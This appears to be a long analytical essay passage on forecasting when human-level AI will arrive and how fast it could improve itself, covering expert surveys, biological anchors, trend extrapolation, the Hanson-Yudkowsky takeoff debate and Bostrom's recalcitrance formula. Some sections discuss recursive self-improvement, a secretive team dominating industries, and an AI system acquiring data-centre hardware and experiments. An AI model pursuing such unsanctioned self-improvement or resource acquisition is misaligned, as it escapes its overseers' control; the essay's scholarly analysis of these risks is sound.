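Forecasters may need a theory of the mind to predict when human-level AI will arrive, even if engineers can build it without one. They can't refine their predictions by trial and error, the way engineers refine designs, because the arrival will happen only once, if at all.

### Three meanings of "nobody can time it"

Premise 4 can mean that nobody can name the year human-level AI will arrive or, more strongly, that nobody can give trustworthy odds, such as a one in ten chance by 2035. Only the stronger claim should trouble a careful forecaster. Some sceptics also conclude that human-level AI must be a long way off, but ignorance alone can't support that conclusion.

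To predict that human-level AI is centuries away and not decades, a forecaster has to know roughly how much work remains and how fast it will go. In *In the Year 9595*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2012) wrote that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence", because scientists were "clueless" about how even a roundworm thinks, although they had its complete wiring diagram, and a human mind is billions of times more complex. If scientists are as clueless as he says, he can't know how much work remains or how fast it will go.

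His pessimism has some support. Biologists had had the worm's diagram for 25 years and still couldn't explain its behaviour, so they seemed unlikely to explain the human mind in the next five. Allen and Greaves similarly argued that the necessary science would not be ready by 2045. But this argument relies on evidence about how fast brain science moves, and it applies to AI only if builders need brain science. It also falls well short of showing that the wait will last centuries.

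Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they can't predict when dangerous AI will arrive in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think people should act soon anyway, because not knowing when it will come is different from knowing that it is far off. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard had been the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, but he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

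Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to Shermer's kind of argument is sound. But a missing date isn't enough to justify acting soon, because many other possible disasters also have no date, and nobody can prepare for all of them. Their case for acting soon depends on the chance of dangerous AI in the next few decades being large enough to matter, so they need at least rough odds and can't accept the claim that no odds deserve any trust.

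### Nielsen's calculation

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out which odds ignorance allows. He split the claim that there will be a singularity into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
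- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so the probability of C is:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could hold for each probability, rather than arguing for a particular value. He chose 0.1 to 0.9 for both p(A) and p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B). Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. He regarded both as extreme positions. For a more moderate person, he suggested 0.2 to 0.8 for each of the first two and 0.3 to 0.8 for the last, which gives roughly 1% to 50%.

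Nielsen based these limits on the lack of a theory. He argued that someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance within a century is claiming to know that something will almost certainly prevent it. He thought knowing this would take a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with what computers do, which nobody had. Someone who gives it a 99% chance is claiming to know that there are no serious obstacles. As a warning against such confidence, he cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word were right only 80% of the time.

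If Nielsen is right, ignorance about the mind rules out very low odds as well as very high ones, so a sceptic can't use it to treat the chance as negligible. But his figures depend on how he split the claim. If he had divided event A into two steps, each with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the widest range would have run from 0.02% to about 66%, with no new evidence. A reader who finds every value in the wider ranges equally believable, and treats the three steps as independent, would also get a single estimate of about 14% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55).

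Only p(A) concerns the arrival date, since B is about takeoff speed and C is about its effects. Nielsen's range for the probability of arrival within a century is 10% to 90%. A government could reasonably fund some research based on that range, but it couldn't use it to decide whether to hurry.

### The record of dated predictions

Good's guess of 1978 was one of many. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years to avoid being vague, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

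Vinge sounded less sure five years later, in a discussion on the Extropians email list (1998), a forum for futurists. He called betting "really foolish now" but still ranked the possibilities, with a very fast takeoff first. His second possibility was that there would be no singularity, because people might never learn to manage sufficiently complex software. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast things would change but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

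*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years.

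Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular suspicions about these predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Shermer had a similar distrust of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. The data don't support this suspicion. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of the end of that lifespan. The second suspicion is that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. The data supported this one better, since 34 of the 95 predicted dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

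Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most striking conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. But AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, found that this came from a spreadsheet error. One column recorded the basis for each prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala had taken the entry "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that it was possible only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

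Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions put the arrival date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Each group contains few predictions, and the differences don't show that experts know more, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

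Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for expecting poor forecasts don't depend on the faulty column. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is familiar work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar project, such as making a video game, will take. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, because a proof probably requires a new idea. AI may be even harder to predict, since nobody has stated which ideas are missing.

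This is probably the best support for premise 4, since finding a theory of the mind would certainly take insight. The case weakens if any of several insights would be enough, because people then have more chances to find one. It weakens further if premise 2 is false and most of the remaining work is grind. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examines five predictions, including the one made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, and concludes that explicit models do better than experts' unexplained judgement.

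### Comparing computers with brains

The oldest explicit models compare computers with brains. Moravec started with the retina because engineers had written software that did some of its work. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Vinge recalls a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers this powerful were 10 to 40 years away. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others thought single neurons might do far more than people supposed, which could leave computers ten billion times too weak.

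Exponential growth makes this disagreement matter less than one might expect. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a thousandfold gap takes 15 years, and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 50. An error of a factor of ten million in estimating the brain's computing power therefore changes the date by only about 35 years, as long as the growth continues. But Vinge expected hardware to stop improving before anyone closed the larger gap, if that was the true one.

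Nick Bostrom made a more detailed estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He put the brain's power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They did so in 2005 and 2018, as he had forecast, but human-level AI didn't appear in either year. Bostrom had allowed extra time for software and expected superintelligence within the first third of the century. Armstrong and Sotala object that such arguments work only if the forecaster has shown that building AI requires no new insights, and that forecasters often omit this step.

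Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to account for software in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The smallest is the computation a brain performs while growing up, which comes to 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ per second for about a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years) before she adjusted it upwards. The largest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Between them are estimates for a neural network of roughly the brain's size, which depend on how much data the network would need.

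Cotra weighted the anchors, giving most of the weight to those based on neural networks. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much someone would be willing to spend. The forecast date is when someone could afford the required computation. She got even odds of arrival by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate up to about 2040.

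Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and computers use resources so differently that what one needs reveals almost nothing about what the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody infers that AI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected the builders of human-level AI to use methods nobody had thought of in 2020, which would make estimates based on 2020's methods irrelevant. He also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, which fits Platt's observation that forecasters put AI thirty years in the future.

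A forecast based on a biological comparison can be badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a 1903 New York Times article which supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly easily. On that basis, it suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later.

The comparison with watts is a little unfair to Cotra, because extra computation improves neural networks in a regular way, while extra electricity alone does not. But no one has shown how much computation corresponds to human-level ability, and her anchors range over 17 powers of ten. By most estimates, companies had passed the unadjusted childhood figure by 2023 without producing transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that the method was more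 useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. The evolutionary figure looks like an upper bound, since that much computation once produced human intelligence. But this assumes that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, and Shulman and Bostrom showed that our existence may not be evidence for this assumption.

### Extending trends

A forecaster can also ignore the brain and extend a trend in AI performance. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers of how well AI models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. Models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect the best models to do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard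 by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%.

This forecast doesn't require a theory of the mind, only the assumption that whatever is causing the improvement will continue. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, worked this way for decades. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They thought Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes to continue. Progress in AI has also depended on companies spending several times more on computing every few years, so a financial crisis might well slow it.

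It is harder to decide which point on the trend matters. Nobody knows what success rate on office tasks, if any, would mean that AI systems could take over AI research. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task AI systems can complete. Software tasks are much closer to AI research, but nobody knows what length would be enough either.

Fermi used a trend to predict when his nuclear pile would become self-sustaining. As the pile grew, his team measured the neutrons at each stage and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at that point. They extended the line to find which layer of bricks would be enough. This worked because Fermi already knew from physics what to plot and why zero mattered. Forecasters of human-level AI have plenty of trends to extend, but no comparable theory for working out which trend to use or what value on it would mark human-level AI. Fermi's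 physics was far from a complete theory of matter, so a fairly modest theory of how AI abilities depend on their causes might be enough.

### Forecasts in 2026

A survey can use what people know without making them write down a model. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked several groups of experts about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave even odds of such machines by 2040 to 2050.

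AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its latest round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. The researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The group thinks its sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish much less.

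The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a different target. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 2047.

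The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying these medians, which is only approximate, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The same method gives roughly 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall odds reach 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. The panellists were also predicting what their colleagues would say, and a panellist might expect colleagues to take years to admit that AGI had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, after readers objected that it had presented answers of this kind as plain probabilities.

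Anyone can forecast on the prediction website Metaculus. In July 2026, its question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours criticises the second question's definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. It also notes that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI.

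The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI systems automate AI research during 2027. The group then moved to somewhat later dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Many of these dates have moved closer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and then to 2033. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move, since they could make the change at once. Repeated moves in one direction therefore suggest that the earlier dates were too late. Superforecasters made the same mistake when they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the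 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied were too early, so the record doesn't provide a simple correction for today's forecasts.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22% thought that AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, a definition much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's. It therefore makes little sense to treat these respondents as disagreeing with the institute's experts by a quarter of a century.

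Wording can also affect forecasts when the definitions seem nearly equivalent. In an AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, but those asked about every occupation instead gave even odds for 2098. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the gap was even larger in 2023, at more than 69 years. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. People with a worked-out view of how AI would progress would probably notice that the two questions are connected, so the gap suggests that many respondents had no such view.

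Survey forecasts also depend on the analysts' choices. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some people for the year when the probability would reach a given level and others for the probability by a given year. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The choice of average can change the result greatly. If three people expect AI in 2030, 2035 and 2100, the median is 2035 and the mean is 2055.

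Forecasts also change with the assumptions behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems do better than human researchers on projects lasting a month. Two people might therefore agree about what automated researchers could achieve but still give different odds because they disagree about how soon such researchers will exist.

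Even so, experts disagree a good deal when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave no more than 30%. Definitions can explain little of that difference.

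Different definitions of AGI can't reconcile the AI Futures Project's forecast with the institute's panel's forecast either. An explosion in AI research could begin before any system met the panel's strict standard for AGI. But if it began in 2027 and raised machine ability far beyond the human level within a few years, AGI would arrive long before 2050. At least one forecast must be badly wrong unless takeoff is very slow or the panellists are very reluctant to call anything AGI.

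A theory of how machine abilities grow would settle much of the disagreement over arrival dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI systems would get better at programming and mathematics and gradually become AI developers themselves. They disagreed about what would happen after that. In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. This is Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind, and researchers who disagree about which one AGI requires will give different dates.

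The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar pattern on METR's measure of software tasks. Asked how long a task AI systems would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public all gave medians of between 3 and 3.5 hours. But superforecasters expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Forecasters could agree about the following eight months by extending the same recent figures, but that didn't make their forecasts accurate. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

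## Arguments about the speed of self-improvement without a theory of the mind

Someone who gives up on predicting when human-level AI will arrive can still ask how quickly it would improve afterward. The objection from lack of theory applies here too, as Sandberg acknowledged in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the survey that Yudkowsky quotes and dates to 2010. Nobody understood superhuman minds in general or could bound their growth. People argued about takeoff speed anyway, and each needed a substitute for the theory.

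### Growth equations

Sandberg found plenty of equations for explosive growth, but most of them described economies, populations or stocks of knowledge. In one of the simplest, knowledge X grows at the rate

X′ = g × X^φ

where g is a constant and φ describes how much existing knowledge helps people produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite within a finite time. Sandberg takes an infinite value as a sign that the equation has stopped applying and that some other process will take over, much as physicists do with the infinities in theories of gravity.

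Small differences between such equations can lead to very different outcomes. Sandberg compares two formulas, 1 + log X and 1 + (log X)², for the growth rate of knowledge, X, relative to its size. They agree when X is 1 and when X is about 2.7, and differ by at most about a fifth in between. Yet X always stays finite under the first formula and reaches infinity in a finite time under the second. Anyone who measured only the early growth, with realistic errors, would struggle to tell which formula was right.

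In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modeled self-improvement by treating AI systems as extra members of the computer science community and assuming that a larger community would make computing power cheaper sooner. Suppose computing power per dollar is doubling every four years when machines first reach roughly human ability. If spending at that point adds as much research capacity each year as all the human computer scientists provide, computing power per dollar becomes infinite in the model in under five years. If it adds a tenth as much, this takes about 11 years, and if it adds a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore lengthens the process less than fivefold.

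Solomonoff's model starts once machines are about as capable as people, so it can't be used to predict when they will reach that level. Solomonoff modelled only growth in the number of researchers, each still about as capable as a person, so he didn't need a theory of superhuman intelligence. Most later economic models are built the same way.

Sandberg thought historical data could probably neither support nor refute a model of an intelligence explosion, because they are useful only if the explosion continues a process already under way. If the explosion began with the first human-level AI, earlier data would contain no sign of it.

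### Hanson and More on learning and faster thinking

In 1998 a group of futurists and scientists published comments on Vinge's predictions. In his comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the decisive stage of self-improvement could take a fraction of a second, but he gave no model to support this. Robin Hanson looked for evidence in cases where people had already become better at thinking.

Hanson rejected a picture in which an engineer works on making itself 1% smarter, which speeds up its work by 1%, and the next 1% is no harder than the last. If the first step takes a month, the second takes slightly less, and so on. The infinite series takes 101 months, so the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in less than nine years.

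Hanson thought it was a mistake to assume that each improvement is only as hard as the last, because people usually make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose steadily throughout the twentieth century, without accelerating. Better computers made chip engineers more productive for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because their design tasks also got harder. He added that a single gain in intelligence makes the economy larger once, rather than making it grow faster from then on.

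These examples are good evidence that returns to learning usually diminish. But in each one, the learner keeps the same brain and can't use what they learn to add neurons. Hanson's evidence therefore doesn't show whether returns would diminish as quickly for a machine that could change the equivalent of its brain.

Hanson also drew on economic history. According to Sandberg, he found that world production over two million years fits three periods of exponential growth. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Another such change could bring much faster growth, and Hanson predicted that machine intelligence would cut the doubling time to between a month and a year. He was therefore sceptical only of a sudden takeover by one machine. His forecast does not depend on a theory of intelligence, but it relies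 on two past transitions and assumes that machine intelligence belongs in the same category as farming and industry.

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, was certain that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He observed that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to create anything smarter. In his view, "without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, faster thinking will not make a major difference," since people can already divide a research problem among many minds.

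More's argument is very close to the claim that builders need a theory of the mind, but applied to the machines. It has the same weakness, since engineers have greatly improved AI systems by trial and error. The failure of human scientists so far is also poor evidence about machines that think much faster. By 1998 people had worked on AI for about forty years, and researchers who thought and worked a thousand times faster would do that much work in about two weeks.

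Fast machines could improve themselves quickly only if nothing else delayed them. Max More's better argument was that a fast machine would have to wait for experiments, as Kevin Kelly later argued, and would also have to raise money and work with slower people and companies. More noted that businesses used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected a "surge" in which large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. His argument about delays doesn't depend on any view of what intelligence is.

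### Insights or accumulated content

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a later in-person debate. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff in which one AI system leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, whose engineers have found a set of tools useful for improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to make the next, and emerge only when they can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He thought that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

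The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the technology unusually well, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are seldom enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

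Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its own work. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI system that improved its own algorithms would change the system making the improvements. Yudkowsky thought this feedback, and the way early gains can make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't.

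This disagreement came from two different views of intelligence. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If intelligence consists mostly of a vast stock of knowledge and small skills, no single team is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would have to collect most of that stock itself. Yudkowsky thought the design of a mind mattered much more. If intelligence depends on a few deep principles, a team that found the last of them could suddenly get far ahead. Neither man had a theory that could show which view was right, so their forecasts of takeoff speed depended on hunches about how intelligence works.

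Language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. Their basic design is fairly simple, and similar designs work for text, images and computer programs, which fits Yudkowsky's picture. But most of their abilities come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, and companies have improved the training through countless small adjustments, which fits Hanson's. Language models also weaken one inference on Hanson's side, that machines must improve slowly if intelligence consists largely of content, because a machine can absorb in months what people took centuries to write. However, a machine well beyond the human level would also need a great deal of content that nobody has discovered yet, which it couldn't absorb this way.

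### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky later tried to state the problem without requiring a full theory of intelligence, and in his 2013 paper he treated it as a problem about investment. An AI system, or a group of them, uses the results of its thinking to get faster computers, more computers or better algorithms, which allow it to do more thinking. Takeoff speed depends on how much additional thinking each round makes possible, which corresponds to the number of new neutrons per neutron in Fermi's pile.

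He described three possibilities and an argument for each. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that the process dies out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI system puts in a million units of work and gets back the logarithm of that number, which is 6. If it reinvests those 6 units along with the original million, it gets back the logarithm of 1,000,006, which is still almost exactly 6. In that case, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would, and companies might not find them worth the cost.

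In the "intelligence combustion", AI systems join an economy of billions of people and gradually speed up its growth. The argument is that people have long reinvested their discoveries, which has produced roughly exponential growth. Yudkowsky associated this view with Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that the description was fair.

Yudkowsky defended the third possibility, the intelligence explosion. He argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so increases in intelligence don't seem to have become drastically harder to achieve. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI system could rewrite its own software or obtain more computers within days, without waiting for anyone to build a factory.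 He therefore expected its intelligence to grow much faster than human history would suggest.

Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". One problem is that it uses years of natural selection to measure how hard a change is. A change that took evolution a few hundred thousand years might be easy for engineers or far beyond them, and we can't tell which without knowing what the change was. The point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies a real difference between AI systems and all previous inventors, but it doesn't establish that the returns would be large.

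The 2013 paper was most useful for the method it proposed. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down the curve it believed in, explain what produced it, and state which historical observations would count against it. Someone could do that without a complete theory of the mind, but they would still need an agreed way to measure "thinking", since a million von Neumanns would produce a million times as many hours of thought as one but might not produce a million times as many theorems.

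### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a team puts in ten units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes five, the system's intelligence rises by two units a month.

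In Bostrom's main example, the system contributes to its own improvement. People working alone would have doubled its intelligence every 18 months, and they keep working at the same rate. At the start, the system contributes as much effort as they do, and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The first row of the table gives the results. The other rows start at the same speed and change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

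| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | Time to double | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| halves (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| doubles | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In Bostrom's example, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. In the last row, it doubles within 18 months but then takes over two thousand years to reach a level that Bostrom's system reaches almost at once. Early progress would look impressive in all three cases, so it would be a poor predictor of later progress.

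The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort needed to add the next unit of intelligence. Any prediction therefore depends on a further claim about how that effort changes. Bostrom supported his claim with Moore's law and the record of software improvements. If the same amount of effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each doubling adds more units than the last, so each unit takes less effort.

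The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the effort was not constant, because doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent.

The rise in effort does less damage to Bostrom's argument than Thorstad suggests. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit, and the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold over the same period. If the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell by a factor of tens of thousands. Recalcitrance would therefore still have fallen steeply if intelligence were measured in transistors. Thorstad's more important point is that Bostrom needs a unit of intelligence before he can say that adding one takes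 less effort, and he doesn't provide one.

Thorstad also considers Bostrom's more specific reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers might simplify a brain emulation so that it runs faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad finds each of these improvements plausible but too small to produce a superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that only one clever piece of programming might be missing. This is possible, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. The suggestion reflects the same view of intelligence as Yudkowsky's, in which a few insights account for most of it.

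### Prediction in place of intelligence

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also objects that Bostrom offers no units, and points out that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. He examines whether it would rise by replacing intelligence with prediction, a narrower ability that researchers understand better. Almost any goal requires prediction, so he argues that there will be no explosion if prediction is hard to improve.

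Benthall represents prediction by Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis, H, after seeing some data, D. It depends on how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, P(H), and on how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, P(D|H), compared with how likely the data were overall, P(D).

A system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior probabilities, but Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learned about which ones were better would count as data. Finally, it could get better data, which has no obvious limit but would have to come from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't go far by rewriting its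 own software, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that existing systems are near them. A perfect Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses would take an infeasible amount of computation, so every practical system uses approximations, and some are far better than others. Better approximations could improve a system a great deal before it reached any limit. His treatment of prior probabilities is less conclusive than it appears, because a system can test many learning methods on data it already has and keep the best one. Benthall would call this learning from data, but in practice the system would have improved its software.

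Benthall's argument applies best to an AI system without access to outside resources. A system with access to a company's data centres could acquire hardware and run experiments, and Benthall accepts that the difficulty of doing so depends on the system's surroundings. He calls his argument indecisive for this reason. Its advantage over Bostrom's is that Benthall states his view of intelligence clearly enough for readers to see where it might fail.

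In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala also defines intelligence in terms of prediction. By his definition, an intelligent agent needs few observations to learn which actions will best serve its goals. He relies on psychologists' studies of human experts because he has no precise theory of how AI systems acquire such abilities.

These suggest that experts rely mostly on recognition. One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into the basement, where the main fire was. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was unusual, although at first he thought he had extrasensory perception.

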